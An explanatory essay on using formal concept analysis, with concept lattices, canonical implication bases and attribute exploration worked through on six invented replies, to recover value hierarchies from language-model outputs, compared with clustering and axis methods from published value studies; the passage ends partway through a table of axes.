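# Recovering value hierarchies from model behaviour with concept lattices

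## What a concept lattice is and what "value hierarchy" can mean

Formal concept analysis is a branch of applied mathematics that turns a table of objects and their yes/no attributes into a hierarchy of overlapping groups, called a *concept lattice*. It also yields the rules that hold in the table without exception. Rudolf Wille and a research group in Darmstadt developed the method in the early 1980s out of lattice theory, the study of orders in which any two elements have a nearest common element above them and another below. Wille thought lattice theory had too little contact with the people who might use it. His aim in the founding 1982 paper, reprinted as Wille (2009), *Restructuring Lattice Theory*, was "to reinvigorate connections with our general culture". Ignatov (2017), *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, reports that researchers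 have since applied the method in software engineering, machine learning and ontology building.

AI language models are a possible new subject for it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a worrying symptom, and the reply is frank about the likely cause, urges a visit to a doctor and leaves the decision to the patient. A labeller, human or automatic, might record honesty, caution and respect for autonomy. An *expressed value* is a normative consideration that a labeller finds stated or shown in a model's reply. Many such records form a table, which formal concept analysis can turn into a lattice. The hope is that the lattice would show which of a model's values imply others and which conflict. There appears to be no published study that builds a concept lattice from value labels on language-model outputs, so arguments for and against the idea must rely on related work.

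### From a table to formal concepts

The starting table is called a *formal context*. It has a row for each object, a column for each attribute, and a cross wherever the object has the attribute. Formally, it is a triple $K = (G, M, I)$, where $G$ is the set of objects, $M$ is the set of attributes, and the relation $I \subseteq G \times M$ contains the pair $(g, m)$ when object $g$ has attribute $m$. $G$ and $M$ abbreviate *Gegenstände* and *Merkmale*, the German words for objects and attributes given in Wille (2005), *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies*.

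The rows and columns can be almost anything. *Formal Concept Analysis* (Ganter and Stumme, 2003) uses the Star Alliance airlines as objects and the regions they fly to as attributes. One of Wille's examples is closer to value labels. Psychologists interviewed 48 young people about why some goods cost more than others and sorted their reasons under five headings, such as rarity and production costs.

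Filling in the crosses requires judgement, though. Ganter and Stumme remark that there is no "set of all chairs" in the mathematical sense, because whether something is a chair is partly a matter of interpretation. The same is true of whether a reply is cautious. The mathematics that follows is exact, but its results are only as reliable as the labeller's crosses.

Six invented replies and four values are enough to show the whole method.

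| Reply | honesty | caution | autonomy | warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | × | × | | |
| r2 | × | × | × | |
| r3 | × | | × | |
| r4 | | | × | × |
| r5 | | | | × |
| r6 | × | | × | × |

All the machinery rests on two *derivation operators*. One takes a set of replies and returns the values that all of them share. The other takes a set of values and returns the replies that have all of them. The standard notation uses a prime for both:

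$$A' = \{m \in M : (g,m) \in I \text{ for all } g \in A\} \quad \text{for } A \subseteq G,$$

$$B' = \{g \in G : (g,m) \in I \text{ for all } m \in B\} \quad \text{for } B \subseteq M.$$

So $\{r1, r2\}' = \{\text{honesty, caution}\}$, and $\{\text{autonomy}\}' = \{r2, r3, r4, r6\}$. Applying one operator and then the other gives the *closure* of a set. Starting from caution alone, the first step gives r1 and r2, and the second gives the values they share, so $\{\text{caution}\}'' = \{\text{honesty, caution}\}$. The closure of a set of values adds any other value found in every reply that has the whole set. Repeating the operation adds nothing more.

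A *formal concept* consists of a set of objects and a set of attributes, where the objects are all those that have every attribute in the set, and the attributes are all those that the objects share. In symbols, it is a pair $(A, B)$ with $A' = B$ and $B' = A$. The set $A$ is the concept's *extent* and $B$ is its *intent*. For example, the replies r2, r3 and r6 together with honesty and autonomy make a formal concept. Without r6 the pair no longer qualifies, because r6 has both values as well. The replies r1 and r2 with caution alone don't qualify either, because they also share honesty. In a table whose rows and columns can be reordered, a formal concept is a block of crosses with no gaps that no further row or column can extend.

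Concepts then stand in an order from specific to general. One concept lies below another when its extent is part of the other's extent:

$$(A_1, B_1) \le (A_2, B_2) \iff A_1 \subseteq A_2 \iff B_2 \subseteq B_1.$$

The two inclusions run in opposite directions because requiring more values leaves fewer replies. Ganter and Stumme give the everyday example that "pig" is a subconcept of "mammal" because every pig is a mammal. The textbook *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) calls this order a "generality relation".

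Any two concepts have a *meet*, the most general concept that lies below both, and a *join*, the most specific concept that lies above both. For the meet one intersects the extents. For the join one intersects the intents. A closure supplies the other half in each case:

$$(A_1, B_1) \wedge (A_2, B_2) = \big(A_1 \cap A_2,\ (B_1 \cup B_2)''\big),$$

$$(A_1, B_1) \vee (A_2, B_2) = \big((A_1 \cup A_2)'',\ B_1 \cap B_2\big).$$

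An order in which every pair of elements has a meet and a join is a *lattice*, and the concept lattice of a table is the set of all its formal concepts in this order. Wille's Basic Theorem guarantees that the concepts of any table form a complete lattice, meaning that every collection of concepts has a meet and a join. Even a table with crosses scattered at random has a concept lattice, so only the particular shape of the lattice formed by a model's value labels, not its existence, could be a discovery about the model.

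### The ten concepts of the six replies

Every intent is an intersection of rows, so you can find all the concepts by intersecting rows by hand. For small tables, Ganter and Stumme recommend the same procedure with columns in place of rows.

Each of the six rows has a different set of values, and each set is an intent: {honesty, caution}, {honesty, caution, autonomy}, {honesty, autonomy}, {autonomy, warmth}, {warmth} and {honesty, autonomy, warmth}. Intersecting the rows gives three more. Rows r1 and r3 share only honesty, which gives {honesty}. Rows r2 and r4 share only autonomy, which gives {autonomy}. Rows r1 and r5 share nothing, which gives the empty set. Every other intersection repeats a set already found, so there are nine intents in total.

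The tenth intent is the full set of four values, $M$. No reply has all four, but by convention the intersection of no rows is $M$, so the empty set of replies and the full set of values together meet the definition of a concept. Pairing each intent with the replies that have all its values completes the list.

| No. | Intent | Extent | Names at this point of the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (no value) | r1, r2, r3, r4, r5, r6 | |
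| 2 | honesty | r1, r2, r3, r6 | honesty |
| 3 | autonomy | r2, r3, r4, r6 | autonomy |
| 4 | warmth | r4, r5, r6 | warmth; r5 |
| 5 | honesty, caution | r1, r2 | caution; r1 |
| 6 | honesty, autonomy | r2, r3, r6 | r3 |
| 7 | autonomy, warmth | r4, r6 | r4 |
| 8 | honesty, caution, autonomy | r2 | r2 |
| 9 | honesty, autonomy, warmth | r6 | r6 |
| 10 | honesty, caution, autonomy, warmth | (no reply) | |

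### Reading the line diagram

A *line diagram* draws the lattice with general concepts above specific ones, and joins two concepts by a line when one lies directly below the other with nothing in between. With the numbers from the table, the six replies give this picture:

```
                1
              / | \
            /   |   \
          /     |     \
        2       3       4
       / \     / \     /
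      /   \   /   \   /
     /     \ /     \ /
    5       6       7
     \     / \     /
      \   /   \   /
       \ /     \ /
        8       9
         \     /
          \   /
           \ /
            10
```

Full labels on every point would clutter a larger diagram, so the usual practice is to write each name only once, as in *Line Diagrams of Hierarchical Concept Systems* (Wille, 1984). The name of a value goes at the highest concept whose intent contains it, and the name of a reply goes at the lowest concept whose extent contains it. The last column of the table lists these places. One can still rebuild the whole table of crosses from the diagram.

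A reply has every value that can be reached by going up from the reply's name. From r2 at point 8, upward paths lead to 5 (caution), to 2 (honesty) and, through 6, to 3 (autonomy). No upward path leads to warmth, so r2 lacks it. The replies that have a given value are found by going down from the value's name. From warmth at point 4, the downward path passes r5, then r4 at 7, then r6 at 9. A path must go only up or only down. Someone who went down from warmth to 7 and then up to 3 would wrongly conclude that every warm reply respects autonomy, when r5 does not.

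Point 6 holds the replies that express both honesty and autonomy, so it sits below two parents, point 2 (honesty) and point 3 (autonomy). In a tree of folders, these replies would have to be filed under one or the other. A lattice allows what Ganter and Stumme call "multiple inheritance", and half of the points in this small example (6, 7, 8, 9 and 10) have two parents.

The diagram also shows meets and joins. The meet of honesty (2) and warmth (4) is 9, the highest point that can be reached from both by going down. The formula gives the same answer, because the two extents have only r6 in common, and r6 has autonomy as well as honesty and warmth. The join of 8 and 9, found by going up, is 6. Its extent contains r3 as well as r2 and r6, because r3 also has the two values that r2 and r6 share.

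The shape of the diagram does not show how often a combination of values occurs. Adding a thousand replies with exactly the values of r1 would not change any point or line. Deleting r3 would also leave ten concepts in the same arrangement, because its row is the overlap of rows r2 and r6. To show frequencies, one has to write the counts next to the points.

### Implications, support and the canonical basis

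Four values can form sixteen sets, but only ten of them are intents. The rules come from the other six. For example, caution on its own is not an intent, because every reply that has caution also has honesty.

An *implication* is a rule that every object in the table with the attributes $X$ also has the attributes $Y$. In symbols, $X \to Y$ holds when $X' \subseteq Y'$, or equivalently when $Y \subseteq X''$. Caution implies honesty, since the cautious replies r1 and r2 are both honest, but honesty does not imply caution, since r3 and r6 are honest and not cautious. In the diagram, the name "caution" is therefore at a point below the name "honesty". A premise with several values implies every value named at or above their meet. Honesty and warmth meet at point 9, which lies below autonomy at point 3, so together they imply autonomy.

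Two numbers say how much data stands behind a rule. The *support* is the number of objects that its premise covers, and the *confidence* is the share of those objects for which the conclusion holds:

$$\text{support}(X \to Y) = |X'|, \qquad \text{confidence}(X \to Y) = \frac{|(X \cup Y)'|}{|X'|}.$$

An implication with non-zero support has a confidence of 1. Rules with lower confidence are still useful, and Luxenburger (1991), in *Implications partielles dans un contexte*, extended the theory to "implications with a few exceptions". In the six replies, autonomy goes with honesty in three cases out of four, so this partial rule has support 4 and confidence 0.75. The rule "honesty implies caution", the reverse of "caution implies honesty", has support 4 and confidence 0.5.

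Even a small table has many valid implications, most of them redundant. If caution implies honesty, then caution and autonomy together also imply honesty, so the second implication doesn't need to be listed. A *canonical basis* is a smallest set of implications from which all the others follow. Guigues and Duquenne (1986) introduced it in *Familles minimales d'implications informatives résultant d'un tableau de données binaires*, and it is often named after them.

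Its definition uses a slightly awkward notion, the *pseudo-intent*. A set of values $P$ is a pseudo-intent when it is not an intent itself ($P \ne P''$) and it already contains the closure $Q''$ of every smaller pseudo-intent $Q$ inside it. The first condition means that $P$ has something to imply. The second means that the rules for smaller sets don't already account for it, or rather that one has applied all of those rules and $P$ is still incomplete. The basis then has one implication for each pseudo-intent:

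$$\{\,P \to P'' \setminus P \;:\; P \text{ is a pseudo-intent}\,\}.$$

No other complete set of implications for the same table has fewer members. *Completeness of Canonical Closure Representations Is coNP-Complete* (2026) restates this result. The definition of a pseudo-intent refers to smaller pseudo-intents, so the search starts with the smallest sets and works up, as Ignatov does for a table of four geometric figures. For the six replies, only the six sets that are not intents need checking.

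| Set of values | Replies that have it | Closure | Pseudo-intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| caution | r1, r2 | honesty, caution | yes |
| honesty, warmth | r6 | honesty, autonomy, warmth | yes |
| caution, autonomy | r2 | honesty, caution, autonomy | no: has caution but lacks honesty |
| caution, warmth | none | all four | no: has caution but lacks honesty |
| honesty, caution, warmth | none | all four | no: has honesty and warmth but lacks autonomy |
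| caution, autonomy, warmth | none | all four | no: has caution but lacks honesty |

The canonical basis therefore has two implications:

- caution → honesty, with support 2;
- honesty, warmth → autonomy, with support 1.

Every other rule that holds without exception in the table follows from these. For example, caution implies honesty, and honesty and warmth together imply autonomy, so caution and warmth together imply all four values. That derived rule is valid but empty, because no reply has both caution and warmth. Wille calls a set of attributes *incompatible* when no object has all of them. The word is too strong for the evidence here. Wille's examples include "acute" and "obtuse" for triangles, and no triangle can be both, whereas caution and warmth might conflict or might just happen not to occur together in these six replies.

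The basis also doesn't record whether any reply satisfies an implication's premise, so it can't show that caution and warmth never occur together. If we added a seventh reply that expresses all four values, caution and warmth would occur together, but both implications would still hold and the ten intents would stay the same. An analyst who cares about missing combinations has to look at the extents or the support.

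Support matters for the two basis rules as well. Only r6 supports "Honesty with warmth implies autonomy", and a single honest, warm reply with no mention of autonomy would remove the rule, whether that reply was genuine or mislabelled. Ignatov gives an example from a table of five university students, in which a student's mark determines the student's gender without exception, and attributes this to coincidence in a small dataset. *FCA Using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (Vargas-García and Wachtel, 2024) describes software that prints the number of supporting objects next to each implication and shows rules with no support in a different colour. The same program offers *attribute exploration*, in which the user sees implications one at a time and either accepts each or enters a counterexample. For the rule about honesty and warmth, the user would look for an honest, warm reply that doesn't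 mention autonomy before accepting the rule.

### Three meanings of "value hierarchy"

"Value hierarchy" is a phrase that people use for quite different things, and a concept lattice supplies some of them and not others.

The lattice has a *generality order*, in which one concept lies above another if its group of replies contains the other's. Honest replies that also respect autonomy are a subset of honest replies, so point 6 lies below point 2. Height in the diagram does not indicate importance. For example, the top concept in the six-reply lattice contains no values. A low position does not mean a low rank either. In Ganter and Stumme's Star Alliance lattice, Lufthansa and Air Canada are at the bottom because they fly to the most regions.

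"Value hierarchy" can also mean a *set of dependencies*, which records which values appear only when certain others do. In the six replies, caution depends on honesty in this sense. The lattice gives dependencies as directly as it gives generality, because the implications and the intents carry the same information. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* proves that completing a set of attributes with all the valid implications gives the same result as taking its closure. These dependencies are regularities in the labels and do not by themselves show that the model is cautious because it is honest.

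Most people probably take "value hierarchy" to mean a *priority order*, which determines which value takes precedence when two cannot both be satisfied. This is the usual meaning in psychology. Schwartz (2022), whose theory distinguishes ten basic personal values, holds that people's values "form an ordered system of priorities", and that the trade-off among competing values guides attitudes and behaviour. The lattice orders groups of replies rather than single values, and it contains no information about trade-offs unless someone put trade-offs into the table.

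Reply r5, whose only label is warmth, shows the difficulty. The user may have just said good morning, so honesty never came into question. Or the user may have asked for a frank opinion of a poem, and the model gave only praise, giving up honesty for warmth. Only the second case would be evidence of a ranking, with warmth above honesty, at least when the model comments on poems. Both cases put the same cross in the same cell, so the lattice is identical. Replies such as r6, which are labelled with both honesty and warmth, don't help, because neither value was given up for the other.

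Even if height in the diagram is read as rank, it leaves most of the order among the four named values open. Caution lies below honesty, and no other pair is comparable. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* proves that whenever two elements of a finite order are incomparable, the order can be extended to a full ranking with either one ahead of the other. Of the 24 possible rankings of the four values, 12 agree with the diagram, and warmth could come first or last. The one comparison the diagram fixes reflects only that the cautious replies are a subset of the honest ones.

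Identifying priorities requires a different kind of record, one that lists cases where two values conflict and says which one prevailed. An analyst could make a formal context from such cases, with attributes like "honesty prevailed over warmth", and the resulting lattice could show which trade-offs tend to occur together. But the comparisons between values would come from the design of the cases, and the lattice would only organize them.

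## The case for concept lattices

A concept lattice could describe how a model's values fit together better than a ranking or a set of clusters would, although it doesn't rank them. The researchers who developed formal concept analysis have argued since the 1980s that lattices suit many kinds of data, and their examples include airport gates, shoppers and scientific papers. They don't discuss the values of AI models, so applying their arguments to value labels is an inference, and some of the arguments apply better than others.

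### Why a lattice instead of a ranking or a tree

A ranking forces every pair of items into an order. In *Towards Ordinal Data Science*, Stumme, Dürrschnabel and Hanika (2023) argue that numbers suit a hierarchy only if every pair is comparable and the differences between the numbers mean something. In the 2022–23 German football season, for instance, Borussia Dortmund won more matches than Bayern Munich but also lost more, so neither club was better on both counts. Value labels can also be incomparable. Honesty occurs in four of the six invented replies and warmth in three, so a ranking by frequency would put honesty first, but the warm replies are not a kind of honest reply.

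A tree allows incomparable items, but each group has only one parent, whereas a group in a lattice can have several. Hirth and Hanika (2024), in *The Geometric Structure of Topic Models*, object that a tree has only one path between any two nodes. Gutekunst, Dürrschnabel and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual Topic Aggregation*, chose lattices over trees for a similar reason when designing a tool for sorting through large document leaks.

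Concept lattices also help explain why objects are grouped together. Many clustering methods return a group of similar objects and leave the analyst to work out what they have in common. A formal concept includes the shared attributes, as Kwuida and Ignatov (2021) point out in *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*. It also includes the complete list of members. Stumme, Wille and Wille (1998), in *Conceptual Knowledge Discovery in Databases Using Formal Concept Analysis Methods*, used such lists to examine a month of flights at Frankfurt Airport. Their software showed a count at each point of the diagram, and clicking a count brought up the flights behind it. This let them identify four aircraft that had docked at Terminal 2 while their baggage conveyors were in Terminal 1. With value labels, an analyst could click on the replies labelled only with warmth and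 read them to tell friendly greetings from flattery, which the label alone does not distinguish.

The rules are also explicit, so it is clear what would refute them. A single cautious reply that isn't honest disproves "caution implies honesty", whereas it's hard to say what single reply would disprove a cluster. But it's easy to overlook how few examples support a rule. Stumme, Dürrschnabel and Hanika find it intriguing that every family portrait on canvas in their table of five Rembrandt paintings dates from 1660 or later, but the table has only one family portrait on canvas, the portrait of Titus.

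Lattices can also identify groups that have no established name. Wille describes formal concepts as units "independent of specific concept names", and his lattice of triangles contains several groups, such as the scalene obtuse triangles, that take two words to name. A lattice of value labels might likewise identify replies that are honest, cautious and respectful of autonomy, a manner familiar from good doctors that has no name of its own. But any such group combines existing labels, so a lattice can't reveal deference, for example, if nobody has labelled replies for it.

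The method needs only a formal context, which is a table of crosses, so an analyst can apply it to a closed model, whose developer lets outsiders see its replies but not its internals. Researchers have recovered lattices of ordinary concepts from the older language model BERT, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same theory to activations. A lattice of expressed values, however, requires only the model's replies.

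### From prompts to a lattice

To build a lattice of a model's values, an analyst would first choose the prompts, which largely determine what the lattice can contain. Medical questions tend to bring out caution, and warmth may never conflict with honesty if no prompt asks for feedback on a poem. The analyst then fixes the model version, system prompt and sampling settings, and collects replies, preferably several per prompt because models vary their answers. Each reply becomes a row in a table, and a labeller scores it for each value on a list, perhaps from 0 (absent) to 3 (dominant).

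Formal concept analysis needs crosses, not scores. *Conceptual scaling* is the standard way to turn one into the other, and Hereth, Stumme and colleagues, in *Conceptual Knowledge Discovery and Data Analysis*, give the definitions. A *many-valued context* $(G, M, W, I)$ assigns each object $g$ at most one value $m(g) \in W$ for each attribute $m$. A *conceptual scale* for $m$ is a small formal context $S_m = (G_m, M_m, I_m)$ whose objects include all the values that occur and whose attributes are yes/no statements about them. In the derived table, a reply has the attribute $(m, n)$ exactly when its score has the attribute $n$ in the scale:

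$$(g, (m,n)) \in J \iff (m(g), n) \in I_m.$$

A scale for caution could look like this:

| Score | some caution | marked caution | dominant caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | |
| 1 | × | | |
| 2 | × | × | |
| 3 | × | × | × |

A reply that scores 2 gets crosses for some caution and marked caution. Hereth and colleagues use a scale of this kind for the customers of a Swiss department store, with steps at 100, 400 and 1,000 francs of spending. The rule "marked caution implies some caution" will hold for any model, because the analyst built it into the scale. *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* (Felde and Stumme, 2021) describes a version of the canonical basis that takes such known rules as given and lists only what has to be added to them.

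The analyst could also use a single cut-off and count every score of 2 or more as a cross. The lattice can depend heavily on the cut-off. Hirth and Hanika weighted papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, between 0 and 1 on each of 22 topics. Their lattice had 2,366 concepts with a cut-off of 0.1, 405 with 0.2 and 22 with 0.5. Gutekunst and colleagues chose their cut-off so that about a tenth of the cells would have crosses, which keeps the lattice readable. This is a poor criterion for values, since the number of replies counted as honest shouldn't depend on how many concepts fit in a diagram.

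*On the Lattice of Conceptual Measurements* (2020) shows that the possible scalings of a table form a lattice, up to equivalence, but leaves criteria for choosing among them to future work. For value labels, it would be better to set the cut-off where it best matches people's judgement of whether a reply is cautious, then repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser cut-off.

Software can then compute the concepts and the canonical basis. Gutekunst and colleagues kept only the concepts that covered at least a tenth of the objects, which usually left about 15. Finally, the analyst goes back to the replies and, for each rule with low support, reads the few replies that support it. Computing the rules with a confidence just below 1 is also useful, because the basis omits them and each exception is either a real departure from the pattern or a labelling mistake.

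### Comparing models with a three-way table

A single table can't show whether a rule holds for one model and fails for another. A *triadic context* adds a third dimension to show this. It is a quadruple $(G, M, B, Y)$ of objects, attributes, conditions and a relation $Y \subseteq G \times M \times B$, where $(g, m, b) \in Y$ means that object $g$ has attribute $m$ under condition $b$. Felde and Stumme illustrate it with ten bus and tram lines at a station in Kassel. The attributes are times of day and the conditions are Monday to Friday, Saturday and Sunday. Every day, all the lines that run in the early morning also run during working hours. On Sundays, all the lines that run during working hours also run in the evening. This second rule fails on Saturdays because of tram 7 and from Monday to Friday because of bus 55.

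They call such a rule a *conditional implication*. With $K_c$ for the ordinary table under condition $c$, and $C$ for a set of conditions,

$$R \xrightarrow{C} S \text{ holds} \iff R \to S \text{ holds in } K_c \text{ for every } c \in C.$$

To compare models this way, the objects have to be prompts, since each reply belongs to only one model. A cross then means that model $b$'s reply to prompt $g$ expressed value $m$. Suppose the six replies came from model A, and model B's replies to the same prompts have the same labels, except that its second reply is cautious and respects autonomy without being honest. "Caution implies honesty" holds for A but not for B, while "honesty and warmth imply autonomy" holds for both. The conditions could also be different standing instructions given to one model, such as a medical role and a customer-service role.

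Felde and Stumme also prove that a rule holds under each of several conditions exactly when it holds in the table made by stacking the tables for those conditions. So an analyst who pools the replies of five models finds only the rules that hold for all five, and a single counterexample from one model is enough to exclude a rule that holds without exception for the other four.

They themselves use the third dimension to keep the views of disagreeing experts separate. They advise against merging these views, even by majority vote, because a small change in the data can produce a very different set of rules. The same reasoning would favour separate tables for labellers who understand "caution" differently.

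### Attribute exploration

A table contains only the replies that someone collected. *Attribute exploration* uses the implications that hold in the table to decide what to look for next. It also keeps a list of accepted implications. At each step, a program finds an implication that holds in the table but doesn't follow from the list, and an expert judges whether it holds in the whole domain. If the expert accepts it, the program adds it to the list. Otherwise the expert adds a *counterexample* to the table as a new row. This is an object that has every attribute in the premise but lacks at least one in the conclusion. The process ends when every possible implication either follows from the list or fails in the table.

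Suppose an analyst has seen only r1, r2 and r3, and answers each question by consulting all six replies. The three known replies are all honest, so the first question is whether every reply is honest. The answer is no, because r5 expresses only warmth. The analyst adds r5 to the examples, and the question can't come up again. Taking smaller premises before larger ones, the whole exploration needs five questions:

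| Question | Answer from the six replies |
|---|---|
| Does every reply express honesty? | No: r5 expresses only warmth |
| Does caution imply honesty? | Yes |
| Does autonomy imply honesty? | No: r4 has autonomy and warmth only |
| Do honesty and warmth imply caution and autonomy? | No: r6 lacks caution |
| Do honesty and warmth imply autonomy? | Yes |

The two accepted rules are the canonical basis of the six replies, but the analyst wants rules that hold for everything the model might write. Suppose the analyst treats the last question as open and asks the model for a frank opinion of a poem. The model replies kindly that the third verse doesn't work, and the labeller records honesty and warmth but not autonomy. This reply, r7, refutes the rule and adds an eleventh concept to the lattice. The next question is whether honesty, caution and warmth together imply autonomy. No reply so far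 has all three, so the analyst has to look for one. Exploration therefore leads the analyst to combinations that the original prompts missed, which a fixed table cannot do.

Exploration needs someone or something that can answer its questions. The lecture slides *An introduction to Conceptual Exploration*, by Ganter, Hanika and colleagues (2024), therefore seem to claim too much when they state that exploration is applicable wherever formal concept analysis is. *A General Form of Attribute Exploration* (2012) requires the expert to give a counterexample to every false implication and never to give one that contradicts a correct implication. *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (2017) calls it an "impractical limitation" that the expert has to know the whole domain. Some later versions relax this requirement. For example, the one in *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete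 Contexts* (2019) lets the expert answer "unknown".

### Exploration with retrieved documents

Yang and Lee (2026), in *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, replaced the expert with a small language model. Their objects were rare ataxias, diseases that impair coordination, and their attributes were *phenotypes*, signs such as tremor or slurred speech. The system started with ten phenotypes and no diseases. For each proposed implication, it retrieved passages from short definitions of the diseases, and the language model searched them for a disease that had every phenotype in the premise but lacked at least one in the conclusion. Any such disease became a new row, and if the search found none, the system accepted the rule. It then added a few phenotypes, up to a total of 20, and began another round.

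Yang and Lee scored the results against expert-curated records that the language model never saw, covering 122 diseases, 160 phenotypes and 1,398 crosses. In the table below, precision is the share of scorable rules that hold in those records. Recall is the share of the records' basis rules that follow from the rules the system accepted.

| Language model | Diseases found | Rules accepted | Rules scorable | Precision | Recall |
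|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 18 | 99 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Llama3.2 3B | 44 | 298 | 43 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36 | 263 | 11 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Roughly three-quarters or more of the scorable rules were false. Most of the accepted rules couldn't be scored because they involved phenotypes that the researchers couldn't match to the curated list. Starting with 20 phenotypes helped somewhat, raising the F1 score for rules, which combines precision and recall, from 0.22–0.30 to 0.25–0.41.

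These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one would probably do better. But the documents were also part of the problem. A disease definition often leaves out phenotypes that the curated records list, and the system treated missing evidence as a "no", which can produce false counterexamples. It also accepted a false rule whenever the search overlooked a real counterexample. The system logged contradictions between its rules and its examples, including 132 in the 20-phenotype run with Llama, but never withdrew a rule it had accepted. Yang and Lee therefore describe the output as material for an expert to inspect and do not claim that it is a canonical basis.

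They also removed the search for diseases and phenotypes and had a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, judge all 19,520 pairs of the 122 diseases and 160 phenotypes. This cost 38 cents. Only 22% of its crosses were correct, yet 91% of the resulting rules counted as correct. The scoring may partly explain the high figure, because a rule counts as correct if no disease in the curated records meets its premise.

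### Test prompts in place of documents

There is no reference work from which to retrieve a model's values, but an analyst can test the model itself. To check whether caution implies honesty, the analyst can write prompts that might draw out caution without honesty, such as a request from a worried parent whom an exaggerated warning would keep safe. The analyst runs the prompts, has the replies labelled and looks for one that is cautious but not honest. This is better than retrieval in one respect, because any counterexample is an actual reply that anyone can read. It can wrongly refute a rule only if the labels are wrong.

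Accepting a rule is harder, because a model can produce endlessly many replies and no search covers them all. An analyst can only report how thoroughly they searched. If $n$ cautious replies, drawn independently in the same way, are all honest, the 95% upper limit $p$ on the rate of exceptions satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so $p$ is about $3/n$. With 300 such replies the limit is about 1%, and it applies only to prompts of that kind. Prompts written to break a rule are a poor sample of ordinary use, so counterexamples found with them should be used to refute rules but left out of the counts of how common each value is.

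Asking the model whether its cautious replies are always honest would take much less work. However, the answer would be one more reply, and it might reflect what the training text says about how a good assistant behaves rather than a survey of the model's other replies. There seems to be no direct evidence on this. The nearest comes from Yang and Lee, who also ran their exploration without retrieval, so the models answered from memory. GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 score of 0.67 for rules over 15 diseases, and GPT-4o reached 0.41 over 27. The best score with retrieval was also 0.41, though Yang and Lee caution that the smaller tables make the runs hard to compare. In any case, a model can learn about rare diseases from medical writing, but no text records how it will reply to prompts nobody has tried.

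A model's answers could still be useful when they contradict a rule. If an answer includes a prompt that would supposedly make the model cautious but not honest, the analyst can run it. An answer that agrees with the rule provides nothing to run, so the analyst still has to search for a counterexample.

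## The case for clusters, axes and rankings

Researchers have already summarised the values in AI output without lattices. Some group similar values into clusters, some place conversations along a few continuous axes, and some score each value by how often it is chosen over others. One odd reply can remove a rule from a lattice, but it hardly moves an average over thousands of replies. A few averages also make it easy to compare two models. Scores based on choices also measure priority, which a lattice of expressed values does not.

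### A tree of 3,307 values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, started *Values in the Wild* without a fixed list of values. They sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025, kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on judgement than on facts, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the values in each. If a user complained that their role at work didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

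This produced 3,307 distinct values, with about four mentions per conversation. Human reviewers found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. That result is better evidence that the model's labels were accurate than that it found every value. Any value it missed would leave an empty cell in a formal context. A few values were very common, such as helpfulness (23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%), but three-quarters of all the values each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, or fewer than about 125.

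To organise the list, Huang and colleagues turned each value's name into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for names with similar meanings. They then applied *k-means clustering*. This method starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. It tries to make the total squared distance between items and their centres as small as possible:

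$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $C_j$. A language model named each cluster, and the researchers edited the names. Clustering the clusters gave the higher levels of the tree, with 266 groups at the first level, 26 at the second and 5 at the top: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values.

The number of top-level groups is an input to this procedure. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, reused it for values in Reddit dilemmas. To get from $N$ values to $T$ top-level groups in $L$ levels, counting the values themselves as the first level, they made each level the same fraction $q$ of the one below:

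$$q = \sqrt[L-1]{T/N}.$$

The researchers started with 2,288 values and chose to have four levels, with four groups at the top. The rule then made each level about 12% the size of the one below, giving roughly 276, 33 and 4 groups. Merging near-duplicates left 175, 33 and 4. Because the researchers chose the number of top-level groups, that number isn't a discovery about values, although the contents of the groups could be.

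In Chen and colleagues' tree, "Perseverance in Love" belongs to "Loyalty in Relationship", which belongs to "Commitment", which belongs to "Benevolence & Connection". Perseverance might also be a kind of achievement, but each value has only one parent, so it can't be listed under both. Huang and colleagues found different forms of autonomy in different settings, including "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "team autonomy" at work. Their list keeps these as separate values, so anyone interested in autonomy as a whole has to collect them from the tree.

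A bigger difference from a lattice is that this tree groups values by the meaning of their names, so it doesn't show which values a model expresses together. Caution and honesty would have the same positions in the tree whether Claude's cautious replies were always honest or never honest. The tree is a good way to organise a vocabulary. When two people sorted a fifth of Chen and colleagues' values into the four top-level groups, the tree matched 96.7% of the assignments on which they agreed.

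Huang and colleagues released their tree and the frequency of each value. An outsider can't build a lattice from these, because frequencies don't determine which values occur together. In the table of six invented replies, caution occurs in r1 and r2, which are both honest. Moving the two crosses for caution to r4 and r5 would leave all the frequencies unchanged, but no cautious reply would be honest.

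### Four axes from 309,815 conversations

Anthropic's next study, *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, did use co-occurrence. The researchers first merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations on subjective tasks, divided equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. Claude marked each value as present or absent in every conversation.

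The resulting table is already a formal context, with conversations as objects, values as attributes, and about 105 million cells. An analyst with access to it could compute a lattice without choosing a cut-off or converting scores. However, Anthropic doesn't mention a public release of the conversation-level labels in its account.

The researchers compressed the table into four axes instead of looking for exact rules. Each axis is a number line with a group of values at each end.

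| Axis | Strongest values at the first end | Strongest values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation, adaptability | responsible communication, responsibility |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | positive framing, warmth | rigor, accuracy |
| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance, depth and substance | brevity, respect for preferences |
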